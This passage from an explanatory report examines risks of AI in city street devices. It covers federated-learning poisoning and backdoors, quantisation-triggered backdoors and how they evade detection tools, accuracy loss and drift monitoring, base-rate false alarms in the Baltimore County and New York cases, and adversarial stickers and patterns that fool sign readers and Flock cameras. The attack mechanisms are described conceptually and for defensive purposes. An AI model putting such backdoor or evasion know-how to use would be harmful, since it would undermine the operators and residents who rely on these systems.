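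A single false update in one round raised the model's success on the backdoor task to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. The effect then declined gradually as honest devices continued to train. Poisoning one device's training data without multiplying its update achieved nothing in one round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20% of them.

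They also tested a model that predicts the next word a person will type, with about 83,000 Reddit users as the participants. Eight malicious participants sending false updates were enough to make the model suggest the attacker's word half the time. An attacker using poisoned data alone would need far more participants. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and as 2.5% (about 2,100) in its results.

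*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which vehicles jointly trained a model to detect threats. Poisoned data on some vehicles shifted the model's answers towards the attacker's chosen label, and the shift grew as the poisoned data reached more vehicles and the attack intensified. In tests with a single vehicle, the model still recognised genuine examples of that label, which makes the attack harder to spot.

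### Limiting and filtering updates

The simplest defence against a multiplied update is to limit its size. The server measures each update's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the server scales the whole update down to that threshold. In the one-parameter example, a threshold of 0.5 would cut the attacker's 3.0 to 0.5 and leave the honest updates unchanged. The parameter's new value would be 2.06 instead of 2.31.

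This limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still send updates of the maximum permitted size. The attacker now needs about six rounds to do what previously took one. In the 500-camera city, with ten cameras in each round, a single hijacked camera takes part about once every 50 rounds, and updates from the other cameras keep moving the model back in between.

Other defences ignore unusual values. With a median rule, the server takes the middle value for each parameter instead of the average. In the example, the middle of the ten updates is 0.05, whether the attacker sends 3.0 or 3 million. A trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one most similar to its neighbours.

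These rules assume that honest devices roughly agree, but cameras on different streets may not. Suppose that trams pass two of the ten cameras in a round. Those two cameras each add 0.5 to a parameter that helps the model recognise trams, and the other eight leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.1, so with averaging the model slowly learns to recognise trams. The median change is zero, so if most rounds look like this, a model that uses the median never learns to recognise them, even though the city needs those two cameras to do so.

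Kanjo and Aslanov (2026), in *Node Learning*, note that plain averaging also works less well when devices see different parts of the world, because their updates conflict. Sen and Dasgupta explain that the server can't see the local data, so it can't easily tell data from an unusual street from an attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how much some of these rules reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. They used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simulated devices that held uneven mixtures of images.

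| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages all updates | 86.6% |
| Norm limit | Shrinks large updates, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values for each parameter | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several mutually similar updates | 86.2% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 84.2% |
| Krum | Keeps one update | 46.9% |

The trimmed mean didn't reduce accuracy in this test and the median reduced it by only 2.4 points, so the tram problem isn't always severe. Krum lost almost half the accuracy because it discards nearly everything the devices have learned. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum also made their attack more effective, because a false update that passes as the most typical one becomes the whole result.

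Attackers can adapt to the other rules too. The Little Is Enough attack starts from the average of some honest updates and shifts each parameter by a small amount relative to its normal spread. Each value looks ordinary, but all the hijacked devices push the model in the same direction.

### Why encrypted updates hide false ones

Wingarz and colleagues report that an attacker who sees a device's model updates can sometimes reconstruct the original training images pixel by pixel. With street cameras, those images could include faces and number plates. Secure aggregation prevents this reconstruction by giving the server only the sum of the devices' updates.

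In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose cameras A, B and C have the updates 0.1, −0.2 and 3.0, and C's is false. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 7.

- A sends 0.1 + 5 + 2 = 7.1.
- B sends −0.2 − 5 + 7 = 1.8.
- C sends 3.0 − 2 − 7 = −6.0.

The total is 2.9, the same as the total of the three original updates, because the secret numbers cancel out. But the separate messages don't show that C's update was 15 times as large as B's, so the server can't apply a size limit, find a median, or trace the cause to C if the model later misbehaves. The server could instruct the cameras to limit their own updates, but a hijacked camera would ignore the instruction. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let a device show its hidden update is within the limit, but these proofs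 require more computation, and the hardware may have little to spare.

A city therefore has to decide whether it distrusts the server or the devices more. If one department owns all the cameras and already has the right to view their footage, hiding the updates from its own server protects little, and inspecting them is probably more useful. If several cities train a model together through a vendor, each has good reason to hide its updates from the vendor and the other cities.

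Another approach is to monitor the device instead of the update. Kuchida (2025), in *Edge Intelligence on Command*, trained models on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and observed it with a thermal camera. Training on poisoned data raised the temperature and the processor load. Kuchida proposes a warning score based on such measurements, which would work even when the server can't read the updates. However, this is only a feasibility study, and a roadside camera also heats up in the sun, which could cause false alarms. An intruder in full control of the device could also report false measurements, or send a ready-made poisoned update without doing the training there.

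### The dispute over realism

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on these attacks assumes an impossibly strong attacker. Published attacks often require controlling up to 25% of devices. For Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of devices a realistic maximum for poisoning data and 0.01% for sending false updates, because false updates require breaking into the device itself.

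Their argument is partly economic. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, but would also have to avoid abuse detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that many hijacked phones could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware than from poisoning a model.

They then tested realistic shares of hijacked devices with untargeted attacks. With plain averaging, poisoned data on 0.1% of the devices reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and false updates from 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, false updates reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The authors describe plain averaging as highly robust, which overstates its robustness given the nine-point loss. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With a norm limit, the loss was below one point in most tests, even when the attacker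 controlled 1% of the devices.

The later *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports much of this and extends it to backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had left out. It repeated six backdoor attacks with 100 simulated devices, some of them slow or badly connected. The server chose ten devices at random each round. The attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of all the devices and could not multiply its updates. Several attacks that had looked almost certain to succeed became erratic. On one dataset, an attack worked only at a setting where the model's normal accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. On photographs and text, several backdoors still worked well.

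Chen and colleagues ruled out multiplied updates because these noticeably reduced normal accuracy in their tests, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss. The two studies used different settings, so model replacement may be less reliable than the original result suggested.

Other researchers have proposed that an attacker could control many devices more easily by creating fake ones, which exist only as software on the attacker's computers. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that operators keep these out, and a system that verifies each device can do so. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which hijacked devices don't need to communicate with each other. Each one works out its own false update from its local data and the sequence of models it has received. The attack defeated eight defences across six datasets.

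This removes one obstacle to the attack, but Mouri and colleagues say that poisoning typically requires control of about 20% of the devices. In a system with a million devices, the attacker would need 200,000. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware or a corrupted software update could reach that many, and give a hypothetical attack on the phone keyboard as an example.

City fleets differ from phones in ways that favour the attacker. In a fleet of 500 cameras, one hijacked camera is 0.2% of the fleet, which is 20 times the share of devices sending false updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. If the server picks ten cameras at random each round, the hijacked one has an 87% chance of taking part at least once in 100 rounds. The cameras are also identical, and taking over 100 cameras with the same factory password is easier than taking over 100 phones that belong to 100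 people.

Poisoning lets an attacker affect cameras they don't control, so it is most useful to someone who controls only one of 500 cameras. A norm limit also works best in that case. An attacker who controls 100 cameras could switch them off or falsify their output without poisoning.

The participants can also be organisations, for example 60 cities that each train on their own footage and send updates to a shared vendor. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect little risk in this case, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. These conditions are more likely to hold for a bank than for a town with one IT employee.

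A city that runs its own fleet can also keep a small set of images that its staff have checked, compute an update from them on the server, and give little weight to any device whose update points in a different direction. A phone company may lack this defence. Mouri and colleagues accept that such a trusted dataset helps against poisoning, but object that federated learning is supposed to keep data off the server. This objection is weak for a transport department that already stores footage from its own cameras.

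### Use in cities and documented cases

These attacks on updates matter only where a city uses federated learning, and few appear to do so. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Frameworks for IoT-Driven Smart Cities* describes research on the subject as still limited. In July 2026, the European Union's research programme for smart networks listed federated learning in connected vehicles for traffic management as a proof of concept (SNS JU, *Proof of concept (PoC) of use of federated learning in connected vehicles*, 2026). Researchers have also tried it for traffic signals in China's Xishan district and included it in the design of a camera system for Bengaluru. The traffic model in Dubuque was trained centrally.

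Federated learning is rare even in health care, which has had more reason to adopt it because hospitals can't easily share patient records. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) reports that only ten of 107 health-care studies described deployment in real clinical settings. The paper also warns against confusing installed software with joint training. One German network had its platform in 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training involved six.

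Practitioners interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) said that debugging federated learning is hard because developers have restricted access to the other participants' systems. One said that human approval and monitoring are the main difficulty in regulated industries.

Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 offered no defence against poisoning, so a city that adopts federated learning can't assume it is protected by default. Five of the nine industrial platforms lacked secure aggregation, so their servers can at least inspect each update. A city could ask for the contract to include a limit on the norm of each update and a cap on each device's data, since both are cheap and neither requires the server to store footage.

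None of these studies reports a real poisoning of a city system; their results come from simulations and laboratory tests. In *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020) list AI failures and attacks from 2016 onwards that they consider relevant to cities, and one of them resembles data poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft shut down a chatbot within hours of its release because users had manipulated it into posting offensive messages. The paper points out that cities use chatbots too, including one that residents of North Charleston, South Carolina, use to request repairs.

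The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. An operator who sees a camera miss a vehicle will normally assume it is an ordinary error, and an investigation would need the training data, which the vendor usually holds. Most cities are more exposed to poisoned data and models from suppliers than to false updates, because almost every city that uses AI depends on a model someone else trained.

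## What changes when a model leaves the laboratory for a street device?

The model that runs on a street device is usually a slightly altered version of the one the vendor trained. Training normally uses 32 bits for each parameter, but the chip in a roadside camera may lack the memory for that, or the circuits to do the arithmetic quickly. Quantisation before installation solves this by using fewer bits for each parameter, which changes almost every value by a small amount. The camera then applies the changed model to streets, weather and lighting that may differ from those in the training images.

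### How quantisation rounds numbers

A number with b bits can take 2ᵇ different values. Quantisation spaces those values evenly between the lowest number it has to store, L, and the highest, H. The distance between neighbouring values, called the step, is

s = (H − L) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The device stores a number x as the integer q = round((x − L) / s) and later reads it back as L + s × q. Rounding makes the result wrong by at most s / 2.

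For numbers between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 values spaced 2/255 apart, so the largest rounding error is about 0.004. With 4 bits there are 16 values spaced 2/15 apart, and the largest error is about 0.067. For example, 0.30 becomes 0.302 at 8 bits and 0.333 at 4 bits. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) uses a symmetric variant that leaves one value unused so that zero stays exactly zero, which raises the largest error at 4 bits to 0.071.

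The device also has to round the intermediate results it calculates for each image, and the vendor can't know their range in advance. The vendor usually estimates the range by running sample images through the model, which is called calibration. If nearly all results lie between −1 and 1 but one odd image stretches the range to between −10 and 10, the rounding becomes ten times as coarse.

### Measured effects on accuracy

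Quantisation reduces the accuracy of some models more than others. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose file shrank by 71% and whose working memory shrank by 83%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted five sizes of YOLO12, a general-purpose object detector, and the smallest lost the most accuracy. The detector in *Moving Like a Human* (2026), which tracks people from the air, kept its accuracy only with a carefully chosen calibration method. The software library's default method roughly halved its score without any warning. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a large loss for a model that detects when a person falls.

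The table compares the original models with their 8-bit versions. Detector scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Scores from different studies are not comparable.

| Model | Original | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for tiny chips | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| Aerial person detector, chosen calibration | 0.702 | 0.694 |
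| Aerial person detector, default calibration | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| YOLO12, largest size | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| YOLO12, smallest size | 0.405 | 0.333 |
| Fall detector (accuracy) | 96.9% | 75.9% |

How much accuracy a model loses when it is quantized (run at lower numerical precision) depends on the task and the number of bits. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) found that 8-bit versions of the older YOLOv8 detector lost about 6.5 points of average precision on Android phones, while simple image classifiers, which don't have to locate objects, lost between 0.01% and 3%. In tests on face and iris recognition, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) found that 8 and 6 bits largely preserved accuracy, but 3 bits often caused severe losses.

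A good score before quantisation doesn't guarantee a good score afterwards. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) produced pairs of models that had the same design and similar accuracy at full precision, but whose scores differed by up to 25% once quantised.

The chip adds another source of error. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran an 8-bit image classifier on a range of processors. It was about 75% accurate on an ordinary processor. On a Qualcomm AI chip, the same file loaded and ran without an error message but was only 0.5% accurate, because the chip's software had discarded the scaling factors in the file. Qualcomm's conversion tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. A DEEPX chip rejected this kind of file outright, which is safer because a model that won't load can't be installed.

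Shin also compared individual answers on 1,000 images. At 32 bits, every pair of processors gave identical answers. At 8 bits, processors that used different integer routines disagreed on 35 to 42 images, even though they ran the same file. These disagreements were not visible in average accuracy, because each processor avoided about as many errors as it added. Shin tested only one unit of each device, but a difference in rounding routines should affect every unit of the same type.

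This matters to a city that replaces its equipment gradually. If the vendor of the invented city's 500 cameras replaces broken ones with a newer version that has a different chip, old and new cameras may classify the same van differently. Checking the model's file hash would not reveal the difference, because the file is the same.

### Uneven losses

An average can also hide a drop in accuracy on a few kinds of object or person. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that networks of very different sizes can have similar overall accuracy but behave very differently on a small subset of images.

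Suppose a city tests a pedestrian detector on 20,000 images, 100 of which show wheelchair users. The full-precision model finds 90 of those 100, and the small one finds 70. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which a buyer would probably accept, but the system now misses 30% of wheelchair users instead of 10%.

*CropCop* (2026), a project that identifies plant diseases, compared a large reference model with a small installable one. Overall accuracy hardly changed (98.51% for the large model and 98.46% for the small one). But in categories with fewer than 100 training images, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false ones, fell by 2.6 points on average. In categories with at least 200 training images, it changed by about 0.2 points or less. Most of the loss came from replacing the large network with a smaller one. Converting to 8 bits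 changed the average F1 score by only 0.02 points.

In *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, Neto, Caldeira and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of rounding on face recognition. They tested whether models could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using a dataset with four ethnic labels. Rounding one mid-sized network to 8 bits made almost no difference. At 6 bits, its error rate rose from 1.0% to 1.7% for faces labelled Caucasian and from 2.4% to 5.5% for faces labelled Asian. Calibrating with computer-generated faces instead of real ones narrowed the gap in most tests, though the researchers could not say why.

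Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026), in *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*, offer a partial explanation. Models are less confident about categories with few training examples, so a small rounding error is more likely to change the answer. But *You Never Know* (2024) found no consistent direction in how quantisation changed the biases of models that link images to text. It is sensible for a city to ask for separate results for each group or object type that matters to it, at the number of bits the device will use.

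### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

An attacker can also exploit the rounding in quantisation. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) was an early demonstration of a backdoor that works only once the model is quantised. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that the standard tools for converting models to run on phones and small devices could activate such a backdoor.

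The attack works because quantisation rounds many different numbers to the same integer. Measured in rounding steps, every parameter between 10.5 and 11.5 becomes 11. The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, so the quantised version has it too. The attacker then keeps training the full-precision model until it ignores the trigger, but lets each parameter move only within its own rounding interval. A parameter of 11.0 may move to 11.4 but not to 11.6. Small moves across millions of parameters are enough to remove the backdoor from the full-precision model. When someone quantises it, 11.4 becomes 11 again and the backdoor returns.

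Ma and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, using a small square in the corner of the image as the trigger. In one network, the trigger worked on 0.25% of images before conversion, about what ordinary mistakes would produce, and on 99.84% afterwards. Accuracy on normal images was 98.7% before and after. When they reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changes to the tool could not prevent it, because rounding causes it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the earlier attack from *Qu-ANTI-zation* and also found success rates above 90% at 8 bits.

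Inspecting the full-precision model doesn't help, because it has no working backdoor to find. Inspecting the quantised model is also difficult. Two of the four detection tools that Ma and colleagues tried failed on quantised models, probably because they were designed for 32-bit outputs. Pandey and Ye tried five defences on models with an ordinary backdoor, which is present before and after conversion. At 8 bits, none of the five detected it, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. Even at full precision, though, the detection rate was only 20%.

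Some defences work without finding the trigger. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the parameters before quantising them. The noise pushes some parameters into a neighbouring rounding interval, so the quantised model is no longer the one the attacker prepared.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, make a more targeted change. They quantise the model once to measure how far rounding moves each parameter, δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the original value and Q(W) the rounded one. They then shift each parameter the opposite way and quantise again:

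W′ = W − αδ

α sets the size of the shift. For the parameter that the attacker moved from 11.0 to 11.4, δ is −0.4. With α = 1, the corrected value is 11.8, which rounds to 12 instead of 11. A parameter that the attacker moved only to 11.1 becomes 11.2 and still rounds to 11. The correction therefore changes the rounded values of the parameters that rounding would have moved furthest, which tend to be the ones the attacker relied on.

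Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the attack's success to near zero while preserving normal accuracy. But they choose α partly by measuring how often the attack still succeeds, which a real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A cautious vendor could instead use the largest α that keeps accuracy acceptable.

These defences also assume the conversion tool has not been compromised. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which a compromised tool plants the backdoor through the way it rounds the model's weights, so the original model and its training data are clean. A city that receives only the finished 8-bit file can't apply either correction, so it has to ask the vendor which tool did the conversion and where the vendor obtained it.

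### Testing the installed version

Accuracy tests should run on the converted model, on the same type of device that the city will install. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes a litter detector that failed after conversion to 8 bits. The converted file was about a quarter of the original size, but it ran more slowly and detected nothing because every class score was zero. The developers never determined the cause, but running the file revealed the failure.

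*CropCop* is a good example of how to keep records. Its developers ran the final packaged file on all 16,363 test images, stored the file's hash with the results, and listed the six images on which packaging had changed the model's answer. However, they ran these tests on a server and never on a phone. Shin's Qualcomm result shows what can go wrong in the move from server to device.

The test should include how the camera prepares images, such as by cropping and resizing them. Shin found that a different cropping method changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of quantisation in the same test. One way to test the whole camera is to run stored images through its complete software, then check the lens and mounting with live traffic.

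Such a test would catch the Qualcomm failure, the empty litter detector and a bad calibration, but like any acceptance test, it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

### New sites, night and weather

A model can also fail because the street differs from the training images, partly because it learns whatever separates those images, including features unrelated to the object. The *CropCop* developers trained one classifier on only the borders of their plant photographs. It chose correctly among 120 categories 24% of the time, far above chance, because photographs of the same disease tended to share a background.

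A traffic model could similarly learn that a large shape in front of a certain shelter is a bus. It would do well in tests on images from the same junctions and worse elsewhere. The 95% accuracy that Milestone reports for its traffic model in Dubuque is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in another city.

Cameras produce grainy images in the dark because their sensors collect little light. Karimov and colleagues added artificial noise to test images and measured how far each YOLO12 detector's score fell. Medium noise reduced the smallest model's score by 59% at full precision and 61% at 8 bits, and the largest model's by 27% and 35%. The losses from quantisation and noise combine, so a model that scored 0.405 on clean images before quantisation would score about 0.13 on noisy images once installed.

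Blur like that from a dirty or badly focused lens reduced detection performance by 11–15%, while low contrast and heavy image compression, which also look bad to a person, generally reduced it by less than 2%. Calibrating the 8-bit models on a mixture of clean and degraded images made almost no difference except for the largest model. The noise in these tests was artificial, and real night scenes add headlight glare and lost colour, so a city still needs test footage from its own streets after dark.

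Conditions also change after installation. Dust builds up on the lens, sensors age, and wind can turn a camera so that the stop line marked in its image no longer matches the one on the road. New kinds of vehicle appear, and roadworks change the layout. Wingarz and colleagues say that drift is particularly hard to manage in edge AI because the devices may run different models and belong to different authorities. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but someone first has to notice that its performance has declined.

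### Watching for decline without correct answers

An operator normally doesn't know the correct answer for each image, so it can't calculate the model's accuracy directly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends setting a baseline for each type of device and raising an alert when the outputs or the number of inferences depart from it. It also recommends monitoring sensor health. For a camera, this could mean recording brightness and sharpness, since a loss of sharpness over several weeks suggests a dirty lens.

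The rate of outputs is another useful signal. Each camera in the 500-camera city flags about eleven vehicles a day for crossing on red, ten of them correctly. If a camera starts to miss half of the offenders, it flags about six. A working camera would also have days with six flags fairly often, by chance. Over a week, though, the total falls from about 77 to about 42, which chance would hardly ever produce. The drop could also mean that drivers have become more careful or that a road was closed, so somebody has to look at the footage.

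Models also output a confidence for each answer, and a fall in the average is a warning. If the confidences are well calibrated, the average also estimates accuracy, so about 920 of 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 0.92 should be correct. But developers check calibration on their own test images, and it may not hold on different ones. Confident mistakes are common even on familiar images. Of the 252 errors that the final *CropCop* model made, 82 had a confidence above 0.95.

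These signals have blind spots:

- A detector gives no confidence for an object it never detected.
- If a camera was faulty from its first day, the fault is part of its baseline.
- Comparing a camera with its neighbours reveals nothing if they all fail to recognise the same new vehicle.
- If bus-lane hours change and nobody updates the map, the model's outputs look normal and the tickets are wrong, much as in New York.

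The Canadian guidance adds that a shift in the data may come from a faulty sensor, an attacker or a model whose performance is declining, and the alert doesn't show which.

The only direct way to measure a deployed model's accuracy is to have people label a random sample of footage, including footage in which the model found nothing. With 400 labelled images and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. Two people could probably label the images in a day. The sample gives little information about rare cases such as wheelchair users, so the operator has to collect extra images of them.

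### Why alarms for rare events are mostly false

A model can work exactly as its vendor promised and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people for weapons and one of them is armed. It detects 95% of armed people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the others. The expected number of true alarms is 0.95, and the expected number of false alarms is 99,999 × 0.001, or about 100. The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is

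share true = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of people who are armed (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here the answer is about 0.9%, so a guard who responds to an alarm will find an unarmed person more than 99 times out of 100.

Even if the system caught every armed person, the share of alarms that were true would rise only to 1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 before about half of the alarms were true. To be 95% sure that the rate was that low, a vendor would have to scan about 300,000 unarmed people without a single false alarm.

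The red-light cameras in the invented city do much better, with ten true flags for each false one, mainly because offenders are far more common, at one vehicle in 1,000. The same vendor could sell both products with equally impressive accuracy figures, so a buyer needs to ask how many alarms to expect in a week and how many will be real.

Continuous video makes the problem worse because the model can make an error on every frame. At ten frames a second, a camera analyses 864,000 frames a day. One false alarm per million frames would mean nearly one per camera per day, or about 430 a day across 500 cameras. Developers can require several consecutive frames to agree before raising an alarm, but this helps less when the cause, such as an oddly shaped object, stays in view.

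### False alarms in Baltimore County and New York

On 20 October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's empty crisp packet for a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old, who had been sitting outside after football practice. The system's vendor, Omnilert, analyses video from cameras that schools already own, so the model did not run in the camera.

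The school system's human check worked. According to the principal's letter to families, safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal still reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Press reports said the principal had not realised the alert was cancelled. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended. That is true of the vendor's part, since the software is supposed to pass uncertain images to a person. But with base rates like these, a school should expect nearly every alert to be false, and a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the original alert.

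In 2024, New York City's Comptroller audited a much larger system, the police department's ShotSpotter, a network of microphones on buildings and poles used to detect gunfire. The microphones pick out loud bangs and send the recordings to the vendor's servers, where software estimates the location and classifies the sound. The vendor's staff listen to the recordings before alerting the police. This is pervasive AI, but most of the analysis happens centrally.

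In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. An unconfirmed alert may still be real, because a shooting can leave no casings, victims or witnesses. Based on the audit data, the share of alerts that were real shootings could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%. The Comptroller also found that the company had met its 90% contract target in almost every borough. That target measured how few shootings the system missed and did not limit how often officers were sent to a scene where they found nothing.

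## What can someone near a device do to it?

The errors in Baltimore County and New York were unintentional, but a person near a device can also cause errors on purpose, by putting a pattern in a camera's view or changing the conditions around a sensor. Someone who takes the device home can copy its software, search it for keys, and perhaps use any they find against other devices of the same type.

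### Patterns in a camera's view

An image model gives each possible object a score and reports the object if its score passes a threshold. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image lower the score for "stop sign" the most, then print those changes as a sticker. Researchers call this a physical adversarial attack. People still see a stop sign, perhaps one with graffiti on it. The sticker has to work from many distances and angles, so the designer usually averages the calculation over many simulated views.

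A hiding attack makes a model miss something that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report something that isn't. Attackers rarely have access to the model inside a commercial product. They can instead use a transfer attack, designing a sticker to fool a public model and hoping that the product's model makes the same mistake. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled the sign-recognition system in one commercial car.

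Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars more generally. They borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 car models from bestselling US brands that read road signs and display them to the driver. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks, designed each on two public models, and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Only one of the cars reads both types of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The team tested each combination on three drives.

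Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against models they were not designed on. Both successful combinations worked on all three drives, and both targeted the same car's stop-sign reader. One used an attack with a published transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

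Errors in rebuilding the attacks are an unlikely explanation. On the academic models used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

### Why the cars did better than the laboratory models

Part of the difference comes from how a car uses its model's outputs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, because they store a detected sign until they pass its position.

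This makes hiding much harder. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect a sign and that the attack works on each one with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector gets ten independent chances to see a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign all ten times on only 35% of drives. At 50%, it hides the sign on one drive in a thousand, while an appearing attack with the same 50% rate succeeds on 999 because it needs to work only once. The real gap is smaller because the chances are not independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19.

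Earlier studies mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, which corresponds to p. Wang and colleagues recalculated some of those results for a car with a memory, and published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the model.

Memory doesn't explain all the results, however. All six attacks the team tried on the one car without it failed, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models must account for some of the failures, and an attacker who obtained a car's model could reduce those differences.

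The test conditions also made the sign easier for the cars to detect. The team drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed a car has about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than five seconds at 25 mph. A sticker that failed in the car park might work more often on a street. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by the brands they may have tested, which assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

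### A patterned car and a plate reader

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris wrapped in a high-contrast pattern past a Flock camera at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that, according to Swearingen's project, noRecognition, the camera raised no alert, although the system kept the video. A person watching the video would presumably still see the car.

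The project has published more about its digital tests, in which software repeatedly altered a pattern and tried it against eleven targets, including a detector extracted from an installed camera. The best result on that detector was 148 misses in 240 attempts, or 61.7%. The tests simulated printing and filming, and the software had full access to each model's parameters. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Swearingen's patterns have defeated each of the eleven algorithms, but no single pattern has defeated them all, so a driver would need to know which algorithm a camera runs.

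A 61.7% miss rate per image may also be too low to evade a camera that takes many images. The Flock camera that hackers copied in 2026 typically took about 28 images of each vehicle. If the misses were independent, a patterned car would go undetected in all 28 about once in 750,000 passes. But the images show the same pattern within a few seconds, so the misses may well be correlated. The camera's alert log from Las Vegas would help settle this, but the project hasn't published it.

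Unlike in the tests on cars, the designer of this pattern could practise on the model from a real product, because someone had taken a camera apart. Anyone with that model can then practise against every copy of the camera that runs it, wherever it is installed.

An attacker can fool simpler sensors without calculating a pattern, for example by warming a temperature sensor with a lighter or breathing on a humidity sensor. Sen and Dasgupta note that such false readings can mislead a system without the attacker touching the model. An operator can catch a single false reading by comparing neighbouring sensors, unless the attacker has reached the neighbours too.

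### Cameras that disappear

Stealing a roadside device can be easy. Between 29 July and 1 August 2026, someone in Winona, Minnesota, cut down the poles of all eight of the city's Flock cameras and took the cameras. Police noticed only when an officer saw that the cameras had recorded no recent activity, according to FOX 9's *8 Flock cameras stolen in Winona, police still haven’t located cameras* (2026). An automatic alert after an hour without data would have revealed the theft sooner, although mobile network failures could also trigger it. CBS News' *Winona police won't replace stolen Flock cameras amid growing privacy concerns* reports that the damage came to about $24,000 and that the police decided not to replace the cameras, citing public trust.

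Replacing a stolen camera costs $3,000, which is modest for most cities. But the thief may also have the software and keys from a working camera in a national fleet, and two cases from 2025 and 2026 show what those can include.

### The second-hand Flock devices

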